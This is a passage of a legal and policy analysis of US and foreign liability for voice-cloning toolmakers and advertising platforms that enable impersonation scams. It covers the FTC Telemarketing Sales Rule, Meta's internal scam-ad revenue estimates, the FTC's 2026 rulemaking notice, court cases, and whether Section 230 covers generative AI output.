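Congress ordered the FTC in 1994 to write rules against deceptive telemarketing, and the statute expressly mentions people who "assist or facilitate" it. Swindle's objection therefore does not apply to telemarketing, because the FTC does not need to treat the scammer's lie as the helper's own. Section 5 has no equivalent language, which the FTC gave as its reason for not copying the telemarketing standard into the Impersonation Rule.

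The Telemarketing Sales Rule makes it a violation to give "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule's main prohibitions. These include misrepresenting an affiliation with any person or government entity. When the FTC wrote the rule in 1995, it explained that the help must have a real connection to the violation, so somebody who cleans the telemarketer's office or delivers lunch is not liable. Conscious avoidance was meant for cases where the FTC cannot prove actual knowledge but the evidence points to deliberate ignorance.

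The FTC has applied the rule to companies that resemble AI toolmakers in some respects. According to MyChesCo's *FTC Unleashes Refunds and Robocall Crackdown in a Sweeping Consumer Blitz*, a local news report, the agency's crackdown on illegal calls includes internet calling providers, dialling platforms and soundboard companies. A soundboard lets a call-centre worker press keys to play recorded phrases, so that the person who answers seems to be talking to a fluent American speaker. Soundboards are a cruder form of the voice software the forty scammers rent, and the FTC needed no new legal theory to pursue the companies that supply them.

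In one case against a carrier, the Justice Department sued XCast Labs, an internet calling provider in Los Angeles, on the FTC's behalf in May 2023. The government alleged that XCast had carried billions of illegal robocalls, including some from callers who pretended to be from the Social Security Administration, and had kept serving the customers responsible after repeated warnings. XCast settled in January 2024. The order barred it from working with companies that break the telemarketing rules, required it to screen its customers, and imposed a $10 million civil penalty, which the court suspended because the company could not pay.

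Carriers are unusually easy to put on notice because the phone industry has a system for tracing an illegal call back through each network to the company that let it in. A warning can therefore identify the calls and often the customer. No equivalent system exists for tracing cloned voices.

*FTC v. Walmart* concerned a company further removed from the calls. Walmart's stores offer money transfers as an agent for companies such as MoneyGram and Western Union, and scammers told their victims to send money that way. In June 2022 the FTC sued in federal court in Chicago, alleging that Walmart had ignored warning signs while scammers took hundreds of millions of dollars. The agency claimed unfair practices under Section 5 and assisting and facilitating under the Telemarketing Sales Rule.

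In March 2023 the judge dismissed the telemarketing count as the FTC had pleaded it, but allowed the unfairness claim to continue. The FTC amended its complaint, and in June 2025 Walmart agreed to pay $10 million to settle the case. The settlement did not establish that Walmart had broken either law.

The case shows why the telemarketing rule suits some helpers better than others. XCast had accounts for the companies that made the calls. Walmart mostly dealt with victims sending cash and strangers collecting it, so even a store manager who knew that fraud was common might not have known of any telemarketer. An unfairness claim does not require a link to a telemarketer, because it concerns Walmart's own practices. The toolmaker is closer to XCast, since the scammers are its subscribers.

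### The toolmaker under the telemarketing rule

The FTC would first have to show that the forty scammers were telemarketing. The rule defines telemarketing as a campaign to induce people to buy goods or services, or to give to charity, using the phone and more than one interstate call. A fake bank officer who sells "account protection" is clearly telemarketing. One who tells the victim to move her savings to a "safe" account is less clearly selling anything, though the FTC would say that he is offering a security service. The XCast complaint shows that the agency thinks the rule can cover government impersonators.

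The telemarketing rule fits the fake grandson less well because he asks for bail, and paying it is neither a purchase from him nor a charitable gift. If a court agrees that his call is therefore outside the rule, the toolmaker cannot be liable under it for helping him, even if it knew what he was doing. The 120 fake-relative victims would then be outside both the Impersonation Rule and the telemarketing rule.

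Substantial help should be easier to prove. The cloned voice persuades the victim, so it contributes much more to the fraud than delivering lunch to the scammer would. The toolmaker could reply that a fake bank officer can use his own voice, but help can be substantial under the rule without being indispensable. A scammer with a strong accent or poor English benefits considerably from software that speaks for him.

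Knowledge is the hardest element to prove, and the FTC would have to prove it separately for different accounts. The rule refers to a helper who knows that "the seller or telemarketer" is breaking the law, so knowing generally that some subscribers are criminals is probably not enough. If each complaint identified a different scammer, about 96 of the roughly 160 victims who lost money after the toolmaker had notice thought they were dealing with their bank. Those 96 lost roughly $860,000, about a third of the total losses, which is a reasonable estimate of the toolmaker's exposure under this rule.

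### "Reason to know" and conscious avoidance

The supplier clause that the FTC shelved would have applied to a company with "reason to know", an objective test of whether a reasonable company with the same information would have realised what the customer was doing. The telemarketing rule's conscious avoidance standard depends instead on the company's own state of mind. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A court would probably read the telemarketing rule in a similar way.

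The difference is largest for a badly run company. The table gives the likely outcomes for the toolmaker, assuming the calls count as telemarketing and "reason to know" refers to a particular customer.

| What the toolmaker did | Reason to know | Conscious avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Received no complaints | Not liable | Not liable |
| Read complaints that did not identify an account, and could not trace one | Probably not liable | Not liable |
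| Left complaints that named accounts unopened because nobody had the job | Probably liable | Doubtful |
| Told staff not to open complaints | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Read a complaint that named an account and kept serving it | Liable for that account | Liable for that account |

The situation in the third row is most likely at a small company with a $10 product, where managers may never have suspected anything because nobody read the messages. They might escape liability under the conscious avoidance test, although an unread inbox labelled "report misuse" would look bad to a judge. The "reason to know" test would not excuse them for being disorganised.

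"Reason to know" is the better test for protecting victims, because they lose the same $9,000 whether the toolmaker was careless or cynical. The argument for requiring at least conscious avoidance is that breaking an FTC rule has severe consequences, which a company should not face for an administrative failure. The Consumer Technology Association in effect asked for this telemarketing standard in its comment on the first supplier clause. The FTC could adopt that wording if it revives the clause, because it can require more knowledge than Section 5 does. Only Congress, however, can extend the rest of the telemarketing rule's helper liability beyond telemarketing.

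## Platforms that carry and promote scam advertisements

The toolmaker in the example supplies a voice but doesn't control who hears it. The platform that sold the scammers their advertisements used software to pick out the people most likely to respond to the cloned celebrity, and the scammers paid to reach them. The FTC is considering a rule about this targeting service, and an Australian regulator, the US Virgin Islands and a German finance educator have already gone to court over it.

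### How the system finds a likely victim

A scammer opens an advertiser account with a name and a payment card, uploads a video in which the celebrity recommends a trading scheme, and chooses a goal for the ad. On the large platforms, the goal can be a click, a purchase or a "lead", meaning a person who leaves a phone number. This scammer wants leads because the hard selling happens on the phone.

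The platform reviews the advertisement before it runs, mostly with software. Scammers get past this review by opening new accounts as fast as the platform closes old ones, or by sending the reviewing software to a harmless web page and everyone else to the fake trading site.

An approved advertisement then competes in an auction each time a user opens the app. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, multiplies each bid by its estimate of the chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, then adjusts for the quality of the advertisement, so the highest bid does not necessarily win.

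Suppose the scammers bid $40 per lead. The platform estimates that an ordinary user has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving a phone number, so the scammers' bid to show her the video is worth 0.4 cents. A retired man who has clicked on several investment advertisements this month has a one in 500 chance, so the bid for him is worth 8 cents. A shoe shop's bid is worth 5 cents for either user. The platform therefore shows her the shop's advertisement and shows him the scammers' video. If the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder, the scammers pay 5 cents to reach him, or $25 per lead.

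The scammers' website sends the platform data on which visitors left a phone number, and the platform's software looks for similar people. The software does this for scams in the same way as for legitimate products. A person who responds to one scam therefore tends to see others, even if nobody at the platform intends this.

### Why this is a different act from hosting a post

A host stores what other people write and shows it to those who look for it. An advertising platform has a contract with the scammer, reviews the advertisement before anyone sees it, decides who will see it and earns more when more people respond. It can investigate the name and payment card it gets through the contract, and its review is a chance to stop the fraud before any harm occurs, whereas a host usually learns of a bad post from a complaint.

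The distinction between advertisements and ordinary posts is not as clear as it sounds. Platforms also rank ordinary posts by predicted response, and a scammer can post the celebrity video for free and hope that it spreads. The more reliable differences are that platforms take payment for advertisements and review them in advance. Some platforms also offer advertisers AI tools that write the text or alter the pictures. If such a tool composed the false endorsement, the platform would begin to resemble the underwear maker that printed the labels, because it would have helped create the deception.

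### What Reuters found in Meta's documents

The best evidence of what scam advertising is worth to platforms comes from internal Meta documents described in Jeff Horwitz's Reuters report of 6 November 2025, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated in one document that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and in another that it earned about $7 billion a year from that category. Together, these estimates imply revenue of roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

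Much of the $16 billion is unrelated to impersonation because it includes income from advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Advertisements that use cloned celebrities belong to a narrower group that Meta thought carried more legal risk, which includes those falsely claiming to represent a brand or a public figure. Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion from this group every six months. According to the document, this was expected to exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement.

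Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it had counted many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The estimate may well be too high, but Meta's planners took it seriously enough to use it in setting targets, aiming to cut the share to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025.

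According to the documents, Meta banned suspected advertisers only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. It could also charge suspected scammers more. If banning were the only response available, the threshold would imply that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in place.

The auction example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the platform halves the value of the scammers' bid because it suspects them. Their $40 bid for the retired man is now worth 4 cents, and the shoe shop wins. But if one lead in 20 sends $9,000, each lead is worth $450 to the scammers, so they can raise their bid above $50 and win again. They now pay 10 cents instead of 5, which doubles the platform's income from the same advertisement. According to Stone, Meta's tests found that the penalty reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue, so the penalty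 must have priced some scammers out. It is least likely to work on the scams that take the most from each victim.

### The FTC's advance notice

After the Reuters article, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC to investigate Meta. On 24 September 2026 the agency announced a broader action, an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which it asks questions before drafting a rule. The Federal Register published the notice on 1 October as document 2026-20143, and comments closed on 30 November.

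The FTC says that search engines, social media and other digital marketplaces have amplified impersonation scams. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency's notice describes these firms as platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not the third parties are legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's objection that the ad tools let companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". The conduct at issue is therefore the paid matching of advertisements to users, more than a platform's size or general tolerance of scams.

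The FTC proposed no specific changes, but it may amend the Impersonation Rule or "take other action", as *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports. Withrow (2026), in *R Street Institute Comments to FTC on ANPRM Impersonation*, reports that the agency also asked whether ordinary posts contribute to the fraud, such as sham LinkedIn or Facebook profiles that make a scammer look credible. A rule about such posts would concern hosting, and it would be much harder to defend with the reasoning that supports a rule about advertising.

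The new rule may not cover cloned celebrities at all, because the proposed ban on impersonating individuals has stalled. In its comment on that proposal, Truth in Advertising (2024) cited fake celebrity endorsements as a reason to adopt it. If the FTC regulates platforms without adopting the ban, a platform would face more legal risk from an advertisement in a bank's name than from one with an actor's face. The FTC could close part of the gap by treating a celebrity who sells branded goods as a business.

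A binding platform rule would take effect in about January 2029 if it followed the timetable of the original Impersonation Rule, which took effect a little over two years after its advance notice.

### Unfairness fits better than deception

The phrase about revenue and risk describes a firm that does not bear the losses its conduct causes, which is close to the classic reason for an unfairness claim. To apply the elements to the example's platform, suppose its advertisements brought the scammers 400 leads at $25 each, earning the platform $10,000, and 20 of those people sent $9,000 each. Those 20 people lost $180,000, or $18 for every dollar the platform earned, in addition to the losses of the 300 people who answered the phone calls.

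Causation is easier to show for the platform than for the toolmaker, because the platform selected these 20 people and recorded when each of them saw the video. The FTC would not have to guess which product made the voice.

Whether users could avoid the harm is a closer question. The FTC's consumer alert *Are ads on social media vetted or checked for scams?* (August 2026) explains that people trust an advertisement because it appears in their own feed, and warns that platforms do not always vet advertisements or advertisers thoroughly. A platform would cite the warning as proof that users had notice, but users cannot see how confident the platform's software was that an advertiser was a fraud.

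As with the toolmaker, the result probably depends on how narrowly the FTC defines the practice. Matching advertisements to users greatly helps small shops that could never afford television advertising. Matching them for advertisers whose identity nobody has checked is a narrower practice, and the question there is how much the checks would cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta's staff had put the cost of verifying every advertiser at about $2 billion, with up to 4.8 per cent of revenue at risk from advertisers who would not or could not comply. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion, that share is nearly $8 billion. Some of that revenue comes from scammers, though, and losing it would not harm consumers. The FTC would need to know how many legitimate small businesses would stop advertising rather than be verified, the same uncertainty that decided the result for the toolmaker's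 consent check.

Verification would also be imperfect, because scammers can hire people with real identity documents or take over the accounts of honest advertisers. But it would still give investigators a name to start from.

A deception case would require more. The platform would be liable for its own statements if it promised to review every advertisement and did not. Otherwise the FTC would have to rely on the means and instrumentalities theory, which under the agency's 2025 test applies only if the platform knows, or has reason to know, that the particular advertiser will deceive people.

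Meta's 95 per cent threshold raises the question of when a fraud prediction gives a platform reason to know. Suppose a platform's software rates an advertiser 90 per cent likely to be a scammer, and the platform keeps taking its money at a higher price. A regulator would argue that the score gave the platform reason to know. The platform could answer that a score is only a prediction, and that one in ten of the firms banned at that level would be honest. The regulator has the better argument, because protecting that one firm means accepting nine frauds, and because the platform acted on the score itself when it raised the price. However, a platform that never calculated a score would be harder to hold liable under this theory. An unfairness claim avoids that problem because it requires predictable harm rather than reason to know.

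### Who supports the rule and who objects

Banks have an interest in the outcome because defrauded customers ask them for refunds. According to Targeted News Service, which distributes public comments, U.S. Bank supported a rule aimed at ad optimisation services, and a group called Break the Profile urged the FTC to regulate paid platform practices.

Other commenters wanted a narrower rule. The Coalition to Protect America's Small Sellers objected that the FTC's definition of platforms was too broad, according to Targeted News Service. The concern is understandable because the notice refers to marketplaces. A rule written with Meta in mind could also cover a small craft marketplace that lets sellers pay for a better position in search results but has fewer staff than Meta to check those sellers. A revenue or user threshold would address most of this objection, but scammers might move to services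 just below the threshold.

The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for app makers, asked for liability based on knowledge together with a safe harbour, which protects firms that take specified steps, Targeted News Service reported. The safe harbour could help victims if those steps included verifying advertisers and comparing new advertisements with ones the platform had already removed. A knowledge requirement alone would help them less, because a scammer whose advertisement is removed can upload nearly the same video from a new account that the platform knows nothing about.

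TechFreedom's *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* is the sharpest criticism of the rule. The think tank, which had also opposed the 2024 supplier clause, filed two comments on 30 November and argues that the rule lacks sound legal and economic support. Its president, Berin Szóka, warned that even the biggest platforms would go out of business if people could sue them for recommending content. His warning covers recommendations of every kind, and it is much less plausible for a rule confined to paid advertisements, since Meta's own staff thought the cost of verifying everyone would be painful but bearable.

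TechFreedom's demand for economic evidence is harder to dismiss, partly because the FTC's consumer protection chief, Mufarrige, has made the same demand of others. In AdExchanger's *The FTC's new consumer protection chief plans to be objective*, he complained that the previous commission had "downplayed the role of economics" in dealing with targeted advertising and had not robustly compared costs and benefits. He also said that it was not the agency's job to prescribe practices for industry. A rule requiring particular checks would do that. The FTC could reconcile the two positions by setting an outcome, such as reasonable steps to confirm who is paying, and letting each platform choose the method.

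Withrow, a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street, agreed that impersonation scams need a response but feared that platforms would become liable for harms they never intended. He asked the FTC to define precisely which practices would count as helping scammers. That is a fair request because the notice describes a business model but does not yet describe a violation. Several critics, including the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (according to Targeted News Service), also argue that Section 230 forbids such a rule. That dispute depends on whether promoting an advertisement counts as publishing it.

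Some platforms already have stricter policies than a rule might require. According to *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension* (Rijo, 2026), Google suspends advertisers without warning as soon as it detects that they are using AI likenesses of singers, athletes or YouTubers, even if the advertisements are labelled "AI-generated". The policy suggests that Google does not expect to lose much honest business by banning fake celebrities. It does nothing about the advertisements that Google fails to detect.

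### The Australian case

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's consumer regulator, sued Meta in the Federal Court in March 2022 over advertisements that showed well-known Australians, including the businessman Dick Smith and the television presenter David Koch. The advertisements linked to fake news articles in which these people appeared to endorse cryptocurrency schemes. People who signed up received repeated, high-pressure phone calls, and one person lost more than A$650,000.

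The regulator pleaded two theories. The first is that Meta itself engaged in misleading conduct by publishing the advertisements and directing them to the users most likely to click. Australian law does not require an intention to mislead, so this theory would make Meta liable regardless of what it knew. The second is that Meta aided the scammers or was "knowingly concerned" in their conduct, which requires the regulator to show that Meta knew the essential facts. The regulator alleged that Meta knew about such advertisements and did not do enough, even after the public figures complained.

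The main obstacle to the first theory is a 2013 decision in an earlier case brought by the same regulator. Australia's highest court held that Google had not made the misleading claims in its sponsored search links, because it had not created them and ordinary users would understand that they came from the advertisers. The regulator must persuade the court that by choosing the audience, Meta does more than pass on advertisers' claims. The targeting plainly increased the harm, but it does not obviously change whose statement a user thinks she is reading. By late 2025 the court had not ruled on liability, which shows how long such a suit can take against a defendant with Meta's resources.

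### Suits in the United States

In December 2025 Gordon Rhea, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, became the first attorney general in an American jurisdiction to sue Meta over scam advertisements. Relying on documents that Reuters had described a month earlier, he alleged that Meta knowingly profits from fraud and misleads users about how safe its services are, including for children. Meta called the allegations baseless.

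Combining the claims about profit and safety is sensible. The profit claim depends on a court accepting that carrying the advertisements is itself unlawful, whereas the safety claim requires only a false statement by Meta. The internal estimates could show that Meta knew the statement was false.

The Consumer Federation of America is also suing Meta. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported in July that the federation had told the judge that Section 230 does not give the company "sweeping immunity". Meta's Section 230 defence is the main issue in two older private cases. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose face scammers had used, brought one, and consumers who had answered scam advertisements brought the other, *Calise v. Meta*.

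### A German court treats the auction as control

The clearest judgment so far comes from Germany, where the people scammers had imitated sued Meta. The scammers had used the name of Finanzfluss, a financial education brand, and the face of its co-founder, Thomas Kehl, to draw people into investment frauds on Facebook and Instagram. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* that the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled against Meta on 16 September 2026.

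Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for what its users store if it does not know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. Meta argued that it was a neutral host and that advertisers were responsible for content, targeting and placement. The court disagreed because Meta's auction and feed algorithms give it control over what users see. It applied that reasoning to ordinary posts as well as advertisements, which goes further than the FTC would need to.

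The court ordered Meta to stop distributing the fakes, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ban covers the examples in the court file and close variations on them, so Meta would still violate it by distributing a fake that only adds digits to the brand's name. The court dismissed the broadly worded parts of the request, so the order is closer to a duty to recognise a known fraud than a duty to detect every new one. Meta must also pay damages and tell the plaintiffs how many views each fake received and how much revenue it earned. That disclosure could matter more than the fines, because it would replace disputed internal estimates with figures for individual advertisements. The judgment is not final.

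### Bills and new duties

Legislation would settle questions that judges must otherwise decide in the suits. US Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced the SCAM Act in early 2026. It would require platforms to verify their advertisers and take reasonable steps against fraudulent advertisements, and the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The platform in the example would then be accountable for letting an unverified account run the celebrity video, even if no one had complained.

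Australia passed a broader law, the Scams Prevention Framework, in February 2025. It allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties that can reach A$50 million or more. European Union negotiators took a different approach in their November 2025 agreement on payment services, which lets a bank that refunds a defrauded customer recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. That rule would give banks a reason to report scam advertisements promptly, because each report would notify the platform. It would not help a bank whose customer saw the advertisement before anyone had reported it.

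## Section 230 and free speech as defences

In cases about scam advertisements, American courts usually have to decide whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the platform before they consider whether it acted unfairly. Congress passed the section in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over what their users post. It has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and a few other subjects, but none for the FTC Act, so it can block claims by regulators as well as private plaintiffs. AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects their software or what it produces.

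### The three parts of the immunity

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026), the Ninth Circuit applied its usual test for Section 230 immunity. A defendant is immune if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the disputed information. Almost any website or app meets the first condition, so the arguments concern the other two.

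Judges decide whether a claim treats the defendant as a publisher by asking what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability, whatever the claim is called. If the defendant would have had to review, edit or remove other people's material, the claim treats it as a publisher, even if the plaintiff calls the website a defective product.

The last condition depends on who counts as an "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An advertisement can therefore have two providers, and a platform that helped create it can't treat it as solely the advertiser's.

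If courts read the words "in part" in Section 230 literally, a website would lose its immunity by correcting a user's spelling. Courts avoid that result by requiring a material contribution to whatever makes the content unlawful. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to Roommates.com, which made people looking for housing answer questions about sex and sexual orientation. The site lost its immunity for the questions and for searches based on the answers, but kept it for a blank comments box where users wrote discriminatory remarks without prompting.

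### Accusearch and LeadClick

Accusearch, the company that sold phone records, argued that its outside researchers had provided the information. The Tenth Circuit held in 2009 that a service is responsible for developing unlawful content if it specifically encourages the part that is unlawful. Accusearch had paid its researchers to get confidential records, so it counted as a provider of the information too. Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed with the result for a simpler reason. He thought the FTC was suing over how the company acquired the records, which was its own conduct and not publishing.

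The Second Circuit relied on both kinds of reasoning in *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016). LeadClick managed a network of marketers who earned a commission on sales of weight-loss products. Some of them advertised on pages made to look like news reports, with invented reporters and customer comments. LeadClick did not write the pages, but its staff knew about them, sometimes asked for changes, and bought advertising space on real news sites to resell to the marketers. The court held that LeadClick had helped develop the deceptive content, and that the FTC was holding it liable for its own deception and not as a publisher.

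According to the court, a firm also engages in deception itself under Section 5 if it knows of the deception and either takes part directly or has authority to control the content. This rule helps the FTC because a platform plainly has authority over the advertisements it reviews. The agency would still have to prove that the platform knew of the deception. In LeadClick, by contrast, the company's staff had looked at the fake pages themselves.

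### What survived in the scam advertising cases

*Calise v. Meta* is the leading appeal decision on scam advertisements. Two users who had lost money claimed that Meta actively sought advertisers in China. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, they alleged that Meta did so knowing that about 30 per cent of these advertisers broke its policies. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. The unfair competition claim matters most here because it rested on California's equivalent of Section 5.

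The contract claims survived. California Insider's *Court Rules Meta Must Face Lawsuit Over Fraudulent Ads* quotes the court as reasoning that if Meta promised in its terms to "take appropriate action" against scam advertisements, it took on a duty separate from its role as publisher. In March 2026, however, Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, dismissed a similar contract claim because he read Meta's terms as binding its users but stating only aspirations for Meta. A company can therefore reduce this risk by redrafting its terms.

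Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, sued YouTube after scammers hijacked popular channels and showed videos in which he seemed to promise to double any bitcoin that viewers sent. In 2024 a California appeal court ruled that Section 230 covered most of the claims, but it let the plaintiffs amend their complaint to pursue their allegation that YouTube had put verification badges on the hijacked channels. A badge is YouTube's own statement that a channel is authentic. If a platform gave the example's fake celebrity a "verified" mark, a regulator could bring an ordinary deception case about the mark.

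In *Forrest v. Meta*, also in 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss Andrew Forrest's suit under Section 230, because Meta's advertising tools might have helped determine what the scam advertisements looked like. Two decisions by Seeborg on 24 March 2026 show how important that allegation is to the Section 230 defence. Both concerned criminals who used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling their own shares.

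In *Bouck v. Meta*, the advertisements showed apparent endorsements from the television investor Kevin O'Leary and from Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes three Meta tools that the plaintiffs alleged the scammers had used. The first chose the format and layout, the second recombined the advertiser's pictures and text, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images. In a test, a Reuters reporter asked the third tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". It produced several, including one about escaping from living "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". The reporter had written neither phrase. Seeborg held that this language was Meta's creation, even though a scammer's request had prompted it, so Section 230 did not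 justify dismissal.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the fraud, not that Meta had co-created the advertisements (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). Judge Seeborg dismissed the suit because the scammers alone had decided to fake the endorsements and Meta's targeting tools were neutral.

On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* case under a 1998 statute that bars most private class actions under state law over false statements about nationally traded securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to investors. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a "switcheroo", in which the argument that defeats Section 230 also defeats the claim, and notes that two similar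 suits failed in July. The 1998 statute does not restrict the FTC or state attorneys general, who can use the March reasoning, although for now it is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations.

Seeborg also thought a jury could find that Meta knew of the fraud, since the advertisements were obviously absurd and had passed its review. Meta replied that software did the reviewing, but Seeborg would not let it deny knowledge by delegating the work to a program. Tushnet objects that this penalises a company for having automated review instead of none, and Goldman thinks the judge skipped the question of when a machine "knows" something. These objections are fair, but weaker where the software had flagged the advertisement.

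According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial court's rejection of its Section 230 defence to suits by state attorneys general, school districts and others. Meta must wait until the case ends. A platform that fails to get a scam advertising case dismissed now faces document requests and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, which gives it more reason to settle.

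### Is recommending an advertisement the same as publishing it?

The FTC's 2026 notice concerns the amplification that *Suddeth* held immune. According to TechFreedom, the agency reads Section 230 as protecting little more than passive hosting, so it does not cover a platform that recommends or promotes other people's content. The FTC relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* and *Anderson v. TikTok*.

*Moody* (2024) was a First Amendment case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court explained that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its standards. Two months later the Third Circuit applied that idea to Section 230 in a suit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if recommendations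 are the platform's own expression, they are not information provided by another, and it let part of the suit proceed.

TechFreedom argues that the Third Circuit drew the wrong conclusion, because *Moody* recognised that publishing has always included recommending, and Section 230 forbids treating a platform as a publisher. It also cites statutory terms such as "pick", "filter" and "organize", and says that all but one of the appeal courts are against the FTC. It adds that the Supreme Court declined to adopt similar theories in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). That last point is worth little, because the Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230.

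The textual argument is better but incomplete. The words it relies on come from a definition of the software providers that count as an interactive computer service. Under that definition, a service can organise content and still qualify for protection, but the definition does not settle whether the protection covers a legal claim about how the service organises content.

*Moody* also helps the FTC less with advertisements than with ordinary feeds. The Court expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to content standards, and an advertising auction driven by predicted clicks resembles such a feed. If the auction expresses nothing, the FTC cannot use the Third Circuit's argument that a platform can be liable for its own expression, and must instead persuade a court that paid matching is not publishing. That is difficult because newspapers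 have sold advertising space for centuries, though they did not select individual readers by how likely they were to respond to a fraud.

The FTC would currently lose in the Ninth Circuit. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Rohingya plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's algorithms had promoted posts inciting violence against them in Myanmar. A three-judge panel dismissed the suit in April 2026, holding that matching users with content is publishing, even if they never asked for it. But all three judges criticized the precedents that bound them. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit publishing to traditional decisions such as whether to print, withdraw or alter content, as the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* reports. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, added that the court had turned Section 230 into an all-purpose shield.

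The plaintiffs asked the full court to reconsider, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. On 3 November, the Ninth Circuit still applied the older precedents in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), rejecting a trafficking victim's claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected her with traffickers. The judges held that *Moody* had not overruled those precedents, but they reversed the dismissal of another part of the suit. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

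Where a company challenges an FTC rule matters a great deal, because it can choose the D.C. Circuit or the circuit where it has its main office, which for Meta and Google is the Ninth. Since *Loper Bright*, no court has to defer to the agency's reading of the statute. TechFreedom is therefore right about the law in most of the country, and a rule that relied only on recommendation would be a gamble on the Supreme Court. The Third Circuit's contrary position makes that risk defensible.

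### Is a model's output the developer's own content?

No appeal court has decided whether Section 230 covers text or audio that a generative model produces. The argument for immunity is that models learn from text other people wrote and respond to a request the user typed, so their output is other people's information rearranged, as in a search engine's summary of a web page. Jung (2024), a lawyer at TechFreedom, told the FTC that immunity would probably depend on whether a particular output augments third-party information or is the tool's own creation.

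The argument against immunity is that no third party wrote the chatbot's output. If a search engine shows somebody else's words, that person can be sued over them, but when a chatbot invents a medical licence number, there is nobody else to sue. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who drafted Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI, although courts give little weight to what legislators say decades later. During the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and choosing content and would be unprotected, but his remark has no legal force.

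AI developers have often avoided testing whether Section 230 covers generated text. Character Technologies did not rely on it when asking a Florida court to dismiss the best-known chatbot case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds. *Bouck* comes closest to a holding. On Goldman's reading, the immunity does not cover anything new that a model adds, but may cover material it copies from a user or an index. That seems the most natural reading of "in whole or in part", because a firm whose model composes a sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it.

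In the example, the answer differs for the cloned voice, the script and the advertisement.

The toolmaker can reasonably argue that it did not materially contribute to the deception, because the scammer wrote the words and, unlike Meta's tool in *Bouck*, the software invented no false statement. But the software did supply the false identity, so a court could rule for either side on that question. The toolmaker would more likely lose on whether the claim treats it as a publisher. A claim about its missing consent check does not, because the toolmaker sends an audio file to a paying customer and publishes nothing to the grandmother.

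The developer's immunity for the fake bank officer's script depends largely on what the scammer typed. If he wrote the script himself and asked the chatbot to correct his English, the false statements are his. If he asked for a convincing call from a bank's fraud department and the model supplied the story about suspicious transactions, the developer helped create the content and its immunity is doubtful. Even if the developer lost its immunity, the FTC would still have to meet its own knowledge test to hold it liable.

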